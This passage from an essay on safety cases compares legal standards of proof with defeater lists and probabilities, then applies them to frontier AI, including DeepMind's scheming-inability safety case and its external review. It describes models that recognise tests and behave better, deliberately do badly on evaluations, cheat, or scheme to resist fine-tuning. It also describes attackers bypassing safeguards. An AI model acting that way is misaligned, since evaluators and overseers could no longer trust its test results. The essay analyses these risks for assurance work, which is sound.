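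Gardiner's theory gives a further reason to distrust the i|n score. Under the theory, a party must rule out all the alternatives that the standard of proof makes relevant. Gardiner warns against counting possibilities because anyone can divide one into several, and so questions whether a phrase such as "most of the possibilities" has a clear meaning. Graydon made the same complaint about counting defeaters. Eliminating many possibilities may also do little to settle the question. In a detective novel, the clues may rule out dozens of possibilities about the suspects and still leave each suspect about equally likely to be the murderer just before the last chapter.

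The resemblance is imperfect because a relevant alternative must be a way for the claim to be false, and only rebutting defeaters meet that condition. "The engineers tested the wrong version" is an undermining defeater, and the system could be safe even if they did. To turn it into an alternative in Gardiner's sense, an assessor would have to describe a case in which the system is unsafe and the tests missed this because the engineers tested the wrong version. Trying this helps an assessor judge how serious a defeater is. If nobody can describe a believable case, the defeater may not deserve much effort.

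Assurance 2.0 and Gardiner's account of legal proof also differ over when a doubt starts to count. In Assurance 2.0, raising a defeater makes a claim unsupported until someone answers the defeater. The philosopher David Lewis held a similar view about knowledge, that merely considering a possibility makes it relevant. Gardiner rejects this for courts, because a juror's vivid imagination should not be enough to undo a proof. Engineers have good reason to side with Lewis while they are still developing a system, since investigating a foolish doubt usually does little harm compared with ignoring a serious one. For the final decision, Gardiner's rule seems better. It would stop someone from blocking a system with endless far-fetched objections, and stop a developer from meeting the standard by failing to think of an obvious objection.

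Gardiner also points out that good evidence can make a case seem more doubtful by suggesting new ways it could be wrong. Suppose a woman who accuses a celebrity of assault told her therapist about it ten years earlier, before he was famous. This is strong evidence that she did not invent the accusation recently, but it also raises the strange possibility, which nobody would otherwise have considered, that she has been obsessed with him all her life. Jurors may then feel more doubt than before. The same can happen with defeater lists. In the keypad example, adding the user logs introduced four new defeaters, two of which stayed open. A reader who looks only at the length of the list could conclude that the logs weakened the case, even though they improved the evidence.

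Relevant alternatives theory also has critics. *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* tests it and two related theories against three requirements for any account of a legal standard, and concludes that none meets all three. The paper recommends looking instead to the values that a standard of proof serves. Safety engineers who try to eliminate every relevant doubt face a similar question, because they must still decide which doubts are relevant. In *Relevance and Risk*, Gardiner extends relevant alternatives theory to decisions where acting on a false belief would have serious consequences, and presents it as a rival to numerical probability there too.

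### A safety case that has to beat a rival

Relative plausibility has no close counterpart in either engineering tradition. Much of the theory of argument is about choosing the best-supported of several hypotheses, such as which suspect robbed a bank. A safety case starts with one claim, and engineers gather evidence for it. Goodenough and colleagues therefore concluded that theories for choosing between hypotheses are not directly relevant. A list of defeaters can give many different reasons to doubt the safety claim without including another explanation of the evidence.

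Developers could write a safety case the other way. They would have to state the most plausible explanation on which the system is unsafe, and show that it accounts for the evidence less well than the claim that the system is safe. The following example uses invented evidence about the shutdown system. The "unsafe" explanation is that the valves depend on the plant's power supply and would not close if a fire cut off the power.

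| Evidence | If the system is safe | If the valves need the plant's power |
|---|---|---|
| 4,603 successful tests | Expected | Expected, because the power was on in every test |
| A clean inspection of the software | Expected | Expected, because the fault is not in the software |
| Valves closed on time in trials | Expected | Expected, because the power was on |
| A valve closed two seconds late during a brief drop in voltage | Surprising, unless the log is wrong | Expected |

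The first three rows contain nearly all the evidence but do not help to choose between the explanations. The fourth row, which an engineer might have dismissed as a faulty log entry, favours the unsafe explanation. The table also makes it obvious that the next step is to cut the power to the valves and time them.

The comparison isn't the only way to find this problem, since a defeater list could have included the power supply as an open doubt. The comparison is more useful when one cause would explain several doubts, such as a misunderstanding that made both the specification and the test oracle wrong. Engineers who examined those two defeaters separately might judge each unlikely. A rival explanation would attribute both errors to the same misunderstanding, which would explain why verification and testing both succeeded and is more likely than two unrelated errors.

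The comparison also has weaknesses. The developer may choose a weak rival explanation, so someone else should write it. Beating the rival is also a low standard, because an explanation on which the system is safe could be the best available and still leave a 40% chance that the system is dangerous. Allen and Pardo's criminal standard would be more suitable, as it requires that no plausible "unsafe" explanation remain. But an assessor who applies it has to rule out plausible rivals one at a time, which is much like eliminating defeaters. The approaches differ most at the civil standard, which is too low for licensing a reactor.

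### Nance and the weight of evidence

All of these theories say what the evidence must establish. Courts also have rules about whether there is enough evidence to make a decision at all. Nance's *The Burdens of Proof* separates the burden of persuasion, which is about convincing the judge or jury, from the burden of production, under which the court first decides whether the evidence is good enough for anyone to reach a verdict on it. The book connects this with Keynes's idea of weight and argues that decision-makers need a certain total amount of evidence as well as evidence that favours one side.

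Gardiner gives an example of how the two differ. On the night of an American election, a supporter of the Democrats reads a survey-based forecast that gives them a 75% chance of winning the House of Representatives. She then finds another forecast that also uses turnout, exit polls and the first results, and it gives them 65%. She is more pleased than before, despite the lower chance, because the second forecast has a much better basis and fewer surprises could change it.

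In *Keynesian Weight in Adjudication*, Nance (2016) considers evidence complete when the court has everything a conscientious investigation would reasonably produce. He begins from an old maxim that people must bring the best evidence the facts allow. If a party does not produce better evidence that clearly exists, the court may suspect that the missing evidence would have revealed something more. The same suspicion is reasonable when a developer has run thousands of tests with normal power but has not spent a day running them without power.

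Some probabilists would deal with missing evidence by lowering the probability. An assessor might reduce confidence in the shutdown system from 99% to 90% because of the missing tests. That may well be a fair estimate, but a reader can't tell from the 90% alone that tests are missing. Under Nance's approach, the assessor would return the case to the developer before giving any percentage. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise want assessors to check the argument before calculating, although an argument can be sound without a complete investigation if it claims very little.

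Gardiner suggests that we could measure the weight of evidence by which error possibilities it rules out. A defeater list would then record weight, much as Schum thought Baconian grades recorded completeness.

*Reasonable Doubt, Robust Evidential Probability and the Unknown* (2023) argues that the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, requires enough certainty that nobody has missed information pointing to innocence. How certain a court can be of this depends on evidence about the investigation, including whether the competing hypotheses are detailed enough. For a safety case, the corresponding evidence would be about the search for defeaters.

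Nance's approach handles the gatecrasher case less well, because no investigation could discover whether A paid. Safety engineers are seldom in that position. They can usually get more evidence by paying for it, although the cost may be unaffordable for the strictest targets, as it would be for a billion hours of test flights.

### Where the comparison with trials fails

A court generally has to reach a verdict on the evidence the parties bring, but an assessor can ask for another test, approve the system only for limited use, or wait. The formula that derives a threshold from the losses caused by mistakes leaves out these options. Suppose using an unsafe system would mean a loss of 99 units and rejecting a safe one a loss of 1, so the threshold is 99%. An assessor is 99.5% confident and could settle the question with a further test, which would mean a loss of 0.1 units. The expected loss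 is 0.005 × 99, or about 0.5 units, for accepting the system now, about 1 for rejecting it, and 0.1 for testing. Testing is therefore the best choice even though the case has passed the threshold, and it remains so until confidence reaches about 99.9%.

A trial also has a defence, which has every reason to look for alternatives that the prosecution would prefer to ignore, and a judge who hears both sides. A developer's safety case may have only a busy reviewer, or the developer's own staff, to check it. Shankar called an assurance argument "a brief, not a debate", but courts read briefs from both sides. Goodenough and colleagues say that assurance cases do not need to deal with the exchange of argument and counter-argument, which makes the theory simpler but removes the main way courts discover omissions.

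This undermines part of Cohen's theory when engineers apply it to safety cases. Cohen accepted that one side in a lawsuit might present a weaker case than it could have, but he blamed the litigant, the lawyers or the witnesses for this, not the legal system. If nobody raises an important defeater in a safety case, the people who suffer may be workers or neighbours who never saw the safety case and had no lawyer to blame. An independent team assigned to argue that the system is unsafe would do some of what an opponent does, as long as the developer does not control what the team sees or publishes.

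Finally, most trials concern past events. Either A paid or A did not, and a witness could in principle have seen it. A safety case makes a claim about future demands, in conditions that may change. A possibility that was too remote to consider when the regulator approved the shutdown system can become an ordinary one if the plant later switches to an unreliable power supply. The developer would then have to reopen the defeater, even though closing it was right at the time.

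## Evidence that is sparse and open to manipulation

Engineers developed most of these methods on systems such as reactor protection software. They could run thousands of realistic tests, and the software could not distinguish a test from a real emergency. Assessors of frontier AI can seldom rely on either advantage, because evidence about the most serious harms is sparse and open to manipulation.

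### Sparse evidence

Evidence about a harm is sparse when there are too few relevant observations to estimate how often the harm occurs. With frontier AI, the harm may have happened only a few times or never. Each model also has a short history of use, and its developer usually replaces it before a longer record builds up.

Google DeepMind, for example, published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues (2026) note in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the safety case extends to the model's immediate successors for only four months.

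Four months without an incident would be weak evidence of safety. A model that caused one severe incident a year on average would still have about a 72% chance of going four months without one. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model would never cause such an incident, and thinks that otherwise it would cause one a year on average. Four clean months would raise the assessor's confidence to only about 93%. A reactor protection system, by contrast, can be tested on 4,603 simulated demands before anyone relies on it.

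An assessor can combine the records of several successive models only if the models are alike in the ways that matter. The court that used data on other heroin smugglers faced the same problem. Records of public use also begin too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise while the developer uses it internally, often long before release.

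When observations are scarce, a safety case must rely more on theory. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from direct measurements towards structural and theoretical arguments as uncertainty grows. DeepMind's case depends on the theory that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled people and understood basic facts about its own situation. Testing a model for these two abilities does not establish that severe harm by scheming requires them.

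### Evidence open to manipulation

Evidence is open to manipulation when an attacker, or the model under test, can change the probability that an unsafe system produces a reassuring result. That probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem.

Attackers adapt to safeguards by searching for requests that the safeguards mishandle, whereas a fire in a chemical plant does not search for the one temperature pattern that the shutdown software mishandles. Suppose a safeguard blocks 9,990 of 10,000 dangerous requests that testers chose at random. If real requests also arrived at random, about one in a thousand would get through. But an attacker can keep trying until a request works, then reuse it and share it with others. The probability of failure on a randomly chosen demand is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers will succeed.

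The time an attacker needs may be a more useful measure. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, but the time its testers took to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is a real improvement, although it applies only to those testers and the techniques they knew.

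The model can also affect the result by behaving differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 12 models studied could tell tests from real use better than chance. Recognising a test does not necessarily make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. An assessor therefore cannot correct for the problem by marking every result down by a fixed amount.

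Sparse evidence would improve if engineers could collect more, but repeating a test that the model recognises may only produce the same misleading result.

### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model is safe before running a safety test, and a safe model would pass the test 98% of the time. How much a pass should change the assessor's confidence depends on how often an unsafe model would pass too.

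| Chance that an unsafe model passes | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.994 |
| 50% | 0.946 |
| 90% | 0.907 |
| 98% | 0.900 |
| 100% | 0.898 |

The first figure is 0.90 × 0.98 / (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.05), and the others are calculated the same way. If an unsafe model would pass 5% of the time, the remaining doubt is 0.6%. If it would pass 90% of the time, perhaps because it recognises the test and behaves well, the remaining doubt is 9.3%, about 16 times as much. In the last row, a pass slightly lowers confidence because an unsafe model always passes, while a safe one occasionally fails by accident.

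A failed test is more informative than a passed one. Even if an unsafe model would pass 90% of the time, a failure would reduce the assessor's confidence from 90% to about 64%. Tests that a model can recognise are still worth running because they may reveal a problem, even if passing them provides little reassurance.

### The argument for defeaters

A supporter of eliminative argumentation could use this example to argue that defeaters suit frontier AI better than probabilities do:

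1. A probability is useful only if someone can defend the likelihoods behind it.
2. For frontier AI, those likelihoods are mostly unknown.
3. A list of open doubts does not need them.

The first premise is reasonable when other people have to rely on the figure, though a Bayesian might reject it because a degree of belief needs no measured frequency behind it. Two assessors could choose 5% and 90% for the pass rate of an unsafe model, apply Bayes' theorem correctly, and still differ sixteenfold on the probability that a model that passed is unsafe. A regulator who received only one of their answers would learn more about the assessor's assumptions than about the model.

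The second premise is largely true. To measure how often unsafe models pass a test, engineers would need models they knew to be unsafe in the relevant way. They can train such models deliberately. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Engineers can measure how often these models pass, but a model that became unsafe by accident might be easier or harder to catch than one trained to be unsafe.

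The likelihoods may also change from one model to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small study that its author calls tentative, found that telling one Anthropic model it was being tested made it cheat much less, while telling its predecessor the same thing had little effect. A pass rate measured on the older model could have been badly wrong for the newer one.

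Even people who favour probability have found the likelihoods hard to supply. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case included Bloomfield, but it decided against reporting numerical likelihoods for the evidence in the case because it considered such figures highly subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on one another. The main disputes were also about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use, which more precise arithmetic would not settle.

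The third premise is weaker because it holds for raising a doubt but not for removing one. Anyone can write down "The model may have recognised the test" without knowing how likely that is. To remove the doubt, engineers need evidence that would probably look different if the model had recognised the test, and they have to judge likelihoods to decide whether their evidence meets that standard.

Suppose the engineers read the model's written reasoning and find no mention of a test. If a model that recognises a test says so only 10% of the time, silence is 90% likely when it has recognised the test and certain when it has not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the silence is almost no reason to resolve the doubt. Engineers who resolve it anyway have assumed that the model would have mentioned a test it recognised. They would have had to state that assumption to calculate a probability,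 but they can mark the doubt "resolved" without stating it.

This objection narrows the argument's conclusion. Engineers who do not know the likelihoods can leave a doubt open, but an assessor who has to report a single probability must choose a value for them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. A defeater list can record that situation accurately, but it does not settle whether the developer should release the model. Frontier AI cases will nearly always have some open doubts, so a rule that every doubt must be closed would amount to a ban on release.

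### The argument for probabilities

The opposing argument begins with the decision that a safety case is meant to support:

1. Deciding whether to deploy a model means weighing its risks against its benefits.
2. Weighing them requires some idea of how large the risk is.
3. A count of open defeaters does not provide one.

A regulator could object to the first premise on the grounds that some harms are so serious that no benefit could justify them. But almost any useful model has some chance of contributing to a serious harm, so this regulator still has to decide which chances are too small to matter. The second premise then applies as well.

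The third premise is clearly true of a bare count, which gives trivial and serious doubts the same weight. It is less true of a set of Defeater Cards, which record how severe each problem is and how often it occurs, and so already give a rough estimate of risk. A list without this information can be hard to act on. DeepMind identified several doubts about its own case and said the case would still hold in the near future. The external reviewers complained that DeepMind neither quantified the resulting risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

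In their earlier work on cyber risk, Barrett and colleagues add that a number could help developers of lower-risk systems decide when they have done enough safety work. A list of defeaters has no such natural stopping point.

The main objection is false precision. The figure of 0.994 in the example above depends almost entirely on the assumption that an unsafe model would pass only 5% of the time, yet it looks like a measurement. People who read only a summary may see the figure without the assumption. Barrett and colleagues expect high confidence to be especially hard to achieve when it depends on judgements about future outcomes, as it usually does with frontier AI.

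Supporters of probability can answer that an assessor doesn't have to report a single figure. If the assessor can defend only that an unsafe model would pass between 5% and 90% of the time, the result is a range of doubt from 0.6% to 9.3%. Sometimes that range is enough to make a decision. Suppose deploying the model would bring a benefit worth 1 unit, and deploying an unsafe model would also cause a loss of 5, 50 or 500 units. Deployment is worthwhile on average if the doubt multiplied by the loss is less than 1. This holds across the whole range for a loss of 5 and nowhere in it for a loss of 500, so the range is too wide to decide only when the loss is 50.

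| Loss if the model is unsafe | Largest acceptable doubt | Decision when doubt is between 0.6% and 9.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 20% | Deploy |
| 50 units | 2% | Depends on the test |
| 500 units | 0.2% | Do not deploy |

The assessor can use the range to decide the first and last cases without knowing the true likelihood. In the middle case, doubt after a pass is exactly 2% if an unsafe model would pass 18% of the time, so the engineers need to establish only whether the real figure is above or below 18%. That is still difficult, but much easier than estimating the figure precisely.

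A developer can also make a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it could claim that the probability of damage above a stated amount is below a stated percentage, instead of claiming that a model poses no cyber risk. The evidence may justify more confidence in the weaker claim, as it did at Sizewell B.

The reply from ranges is limited because someone has to defend the ends of the range too. If nobody can rule out that an unsafe model would pass every time, the lowest possible confidence after a pass is 0.898, and a cautious assessor should give the test no credit. If the assessor's starting confidence could also reasonably be anywhere from 50% to 90%, then even with the original limits of 5% and 90% on the pass rate, confidence after a pass could be anywhere from 52% to 99%. That range would not settle even the first case in the table. It would correctly show the decision-maker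 that the evidence is inadequate, but a defeater list could show both that and why.

### When one weakness affects several pieces of evidence

Developers usually support a frontier AI safety case with many tests. If all the tests share a weakness, most of the passes may add very little support, even though a long list of them can look convincing.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model can recognise a certain family of tests. If it can, it passes each test 90% of the time, but if it can't, it passes each only 5% of the time. An unsafe model therefore passes a single test 13.5% of the time. The next table assumes the same 90% starting confidence as before and a safe model that passes each test 98% of the time. It compares the actual remaining doubt with the figure an assessor would get by treating the tests as independent.

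| Tests passed | Doubt if the tests were independent | Doubt with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.21% | 0.95% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.85% |

After the model passes three tests, the assessor who assumed the tests were independent would underestimate the doubt by a factor of about 29. Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the model recognises the whole family of tests, and a fourth test of the same kind would reduce it only slightly.

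Defeater scores can also mislead when tests share a weakness. Suppose engineers have run four tests and resolved three doubts about each: that they tested the wrong version, that they used too few examples and that the model recognised the test. The score is 12|12. They then learn that the model can recognise all four tests, so four doubts reopen and the score falls to 8|12. If they had instead listed recognition as one doubt that applied to every test, the score would have fallen from 9|9 to 8|9. Both lists describe the same problem, that none of the tests can be taken at face value, but 8|9 makes it look small.

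DeepMind's safety case has two legs, one arguing that the model lacks the necessary stealth and the other that it lacks the necessary awareness of its situation. Either would be enough to support the conclusion, but the external reviewers listed the same defeater under both, that the model might have recognised the tests or deliberately done badly on them. The second leg therefore adds little protection against that defeater.

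Tests can also share a weakness because they measure nearly the same thing. DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness, but the reviewers found that nine of them checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. They concluded that the eleven amounted to about three distinct tests. Tests scored by the same program also share a weakness, because tampering with that program makes all their results unreliable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* identifies attacks on assurance tools and processes as a possible route to harm in their own right.

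Engineers can record a shared weakness once, in a Bayesian network or a list of defeaters, and link it to everything it affects, but only if someone notices that the doubts have a common cause. Even the cautious rule of adding up the doubts gives the wrong answer if the system recognised that it was being tested and this made each original figure too optimistic.

A better remedy is to find evidence that does not have the same weakness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three main sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and auditing by people who try to provoke bad behaviour. These sources differ enough to be useful together, but not all of them would help with test recognition.

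| Evidence | If the model recognises tests | If real attackers are more skilled than the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests of dangerous abilities | It may hide what it can do | They may draw out abilities that the testers missed |
| Audits that try to provoke bad behaviour | It may behave better than usual | They may find ways to provoke it that the auditors missed |
| Monitoring of real use | Mostly unaffected, unless it mistakes real use for a test | The record may look good only because they have not yet tried |

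An assessor who worries that a model may recognize tests should therefore give particular weight to monitoring its real use, but a new model has hardly been used. The developer can start monitoring while only its own staff have access, but Apollo Research warns that some of the most severe risks may already be present at that stage.

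## What happened when the methods were tried on frontier AI

Three trials between February 2025 and August 2026 applied these methods to AI safety cases. Steve Barrett of the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce led all three, and Bloomfield joined the second and third. Every trial used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to create, so none was an independent test of it. None compared Assurance 2.0 with another method on the same case.

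### A panel of language models

For the first trial, on cyberattacks, Barrett and colleagues started from a safety case template that Arthur Goemans and others had published in 2024. The template is an "inability" argument, meaning an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm. Its top claim rests on two sub-claims, that the model would not make attackers better at familiar kinds of attack and that it poses no risk of new kinds.

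To put probabilities on such an argument, an assessor often has to forecast what people will do, such as whether managers would switch off a profitable system. Forecasters sometimes use the Delphi method for this, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts, so they used 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, and assigned them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered each question for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below ten percentage points.

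The team first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, by giving every question the same average probability. The panel's answers were less extreme than the humans', which helped its calibration score.

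The panel then estimated the chance that each of the template's eight defeaters would turn out to be true.

| Defeater | Estimated chance that it is true |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data make the evaluation misleading | 73% |
| Cyber risks grow faster than monitoring can follow | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined test scores hide real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a system down | 67% |
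| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Developers cannot see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| The model schemes to resist fine-tuning | 19% |

These are averages over ten runs, which differed by only a few percentage points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage, and it does mean others could reproduce the figures. But it is weak evidence that the figures are right, because 50 copies of one model probably share the same mistakes.

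If the case holds only when all eight defeaters are false, confidence in it cannot exceed 27%, because the most likely defeater has a 73% chance of being true. If the eight were independent, the chance that all are false would be about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of these doubts with more work. A developer could learn from either percentage only that the case is unfinished, but could use the list of defeaters to decide where to start improving it.

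### Why 95% confidence requires 99.3%

Under the template, the developer watches for new kinds of attack after release and responds if one appears. Barrett and colleagues expanded this into a small argument that the developer would withdraw the model within a week. They invented the details for illustration.

Seven parts of the argument need a probability. Three are the conclusions assessors draw from the evidence for each step of the withdrawal. Another three are conditions on that evidence, for example, that a test of the emergency procedure resembled a real emergency. The seventh is the claim that the steps follow one another without delay.

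For 95% confidence in the conclusion, the total doubt cannot exceed 5%. If the assessor adds up the doubts and allows each of the seven parts an equal share, each part can have a doubt of 0.05 / 7, or about 0.7%, and so needs about 99.3% confidence. Multiplying the confidences instead gives almost the same answer, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. A complete safety case would be much larger. With 50 such parts, each would need about 99.9% confidence.

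Barrett and colleagues doubt that assessors could justify such high confidence in claims about future human decisions, so they endorse Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to use these calculations only to compare arguments. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

The 99.3% figure applies only to arguments in which every part must be true, so a developer with diverse argument legs might need much less confidence in each leg.

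### One argument scored both ways

The withdrawal argument has three steps, whose deadlines add up to exactly seven days.

| Step | Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 48% |
| Revision | The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 81% |
| Removal | The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 56% |

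Each percentage is the confidence in the evidence multiplied by the confidence in its condition. For detection, that is 60% × 80% = 48%. These values are also invented, not estimates from the panel of language models.

Multiplying the three confidence levels gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or 21.8%. The doubts are 52%, 19% and 44%, which add to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero. Barrett and colleagues also assumed 80% confidence that there would be no delay between steps, which reduces the product to about 17%.

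Bloomfield and Rushby returned to this example in December 2025. They argued that the product rule, which they now keep for special cases, is exactly right here because each step depends on the ones before it. For example, revising the safety case within five days of detection is possible only if someone has detected the attack.

On this reading, doubt about revision matters only in the 48% of cases where detection succeeds, and doubt about removal only in the 39% where detection and revision both succeed. The total doubt is then 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.19 + 0.39 × 0.44, or about 78%, which leaves the same 21.8% confidence. The sum-of-doubts rule gives a lower confidence because it also counts the later doubts in cases where an earlier step has already failed.

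Their reading is reasonable if the assessor had those conditions in mind when choosing the percentages. If the 81% was instead a general judgement of the revision team, the three figures alone allow any result from 0% to 48%. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same people and budget might support all three steps. The steps would then tend to succeed or fail together, and confidence would be higher than 21.8%.

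The 21.8% figure is confidence that the developer would meet all three deadlines. It is not quite the probability that the developer would withdraw the system within a week, because a quick revision could make up for late detection.

An assessor using eliminative argumentation would list doubts about the same argument, as in the illustrative list below. Four of the doubts come from Barrett and colleagues or the template. The other two doubts and all the statuses are invented.

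| Part of the argument | Defeater | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Attackers hide new methods, and some past attacks went unnoticed for weeks | Rebutting | Open |
| Detection | The monitoring records omit attacks that victims kept secret | Undermining | Open |
| Revision | Staff have practised only with familiar kinds of attack | Undercutting | Eliminated |
| Removal | The emergency test used an old version of the system | Undermining | Eliminated |
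| Removal | Managers under commercial pressure may not follow the procedure they followed in the test | Undercutting | Open |
| Link between the steps | Handing work from one team to another may cause delays | Undercutting | Open |

A decision-maker who saw only the score of 2|6 would know that four doubts remain but not whether they matter. If they saw only the confidence of zero, they might think that withdrawal within a week was impossible, although zero is just the lowest confidence consistent with the figures.

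The percentages for the separate steps are more useful. Detection is so weak that confidence could not exceed 48% even if revision and removal were certain. Making detection certain would raise the result from 21.8% to 45%, while making revision certain would raise it only to 27%. A developer with money to improve one step should therefore look first at detection, unless improving it would be much more expensive than improving the others.

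The list of defeaters is better for deciding what to change. To address the doubt about managers, Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions. The doubt about delays also points to a possible change. The three deadlines use up the whole week, so any delay between them could make the developer late. The developer could avoid much of this problem by taking the system offline before revising the safety case.

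Barrett and colleagues use probabilities and defeaters to choose which doubt to investigate first. For each defeater, they add the probability that it is true to the confidence the argument would gain if it were refuted, then divide by the effort required. With their invented values, the doubt about attacks going unnoticed scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38, and the doubt about managers scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85. The team would therefore investigate the doubt about unnoticed attacks first. The gains in confidence are so small that they hardly affect this ranking, and Barrett and colleagues recommend checking how the results change with different weights.

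Barrett and colleagues could not find a good way to assess the risk from failing to detect a new kind of attack. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has imagined. If doubt about the monitoring remains, Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to estimate the resulting risk before accepting it, which means estimating the harm from those unimagined attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, so that society can withstand attacks the developer did not foresee.

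### An outside review of DeepMind's case

The second trial examined a real developer's safety case, Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six people from Arcadia Impact's taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London reviewed the argument in about four person-months. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the reviewers began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them.

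The reviewers read the case separately and wrote down their first doubts. They then drew up a model of the system, traced ways it could cause harm, weighed the evidence and searched every step of the argument for defeaters. To counter the developer's likely bias, they tried to show that the system was unsafe.

They listed at least 20 defeaters, of which DeepMind had already identified ten. Some examples are:

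| What the defeater challenges | Defeater | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| The top claim | It covers all severe harm from a misaligned model, but the argument covers only scheming | Reviewers |
| The abilities needed for harm | Other software or staff could supply information that the model could not find for itself | Reviewers |
| Human oversight | The model may act too fast for people to stop it | DeepMind |
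| Human oversight | Commercial pressure may lead the company to weaken it | DeepMind |
| The tests | They mainly examine the model alone, without the tools and memory it would have in use | Reviewers |
| The tests | The human results used for comparison are few and unreliable | DeepMind |

DeepMind's argument treated a lack of either stealth or situational awareness as enough to rule out severe harm. In one of their most important objections, the reviewers argued that a model with only one of the two could still cause such harm. For instance, a stealthy model without situational awareness might get the information it needed from its instructions. They recommended that DeepMind show the model lacked both.

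This defeater would greatly change the calculated confidence. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks awareness, and treats the two as independent. If lacking either is enough, the doubt is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the model must lack both, confidence is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the doubt is 19%. An assessor who calculated this before finding the defeater could have underestimated the doubt by a factor of 19.

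The reviewers also looked for cases in which people caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. Two software failures caused such harm without anyone having to deceive a skilled overseer. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

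The Knight Capital example is weak because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike outage passed that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's reasoning concerned deliberate scheming. But a scheming model might need to make only one harmful change that passed ordinary checks, so the CrowdStrike example casts doubt on whether it would need exceptional stealth.

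The reviewers did not assess confidence in the top claim, because Assurance 2.0 leaves that step until last and they had found that DeepMind's argument was not sound and still had unresolved defeaters. They did grade the evidence in words, finding "moderate" support for the claim that the model performed poorly on the abilities tested, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the resulting measures directly useful.

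It was sensible to stop short of giving a percentage, since it would have depended on logic that the reviewers rejected. But a decision-maker still has 20 doubts and no ranking of their risks.

It is also hard to tell how much the structured method contributed. The reviewers reported that many of their later findings were already in their notes from a first, unstructured reading, and that the more experienced reviewers had spotted more of them. As at BlackBerry QNX, some of the benefit may have come simply from asking knowledgeable people to look for faults. The reviewers were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or intended it as research. They judged it by the stricter standards for a deployment decision.

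### What the decision-maker does not understand

Even a sound safety case is of little use to an executive who cannot follow it. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues published a trial of a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a case well enough to act on it. In the trial, four people spent 12 weeks playing the roles of safety experts and decision-makers at a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. The company wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its robots' software.

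The team hoped to use DeepMind's safety case as part of the robot company's own, but it fit poorly because DeepMind's claim was about use inside Google, with Google's oversight. The external reviewers had also interpreted the claim as covering losses above $1 billion, whereas the robot company wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million.

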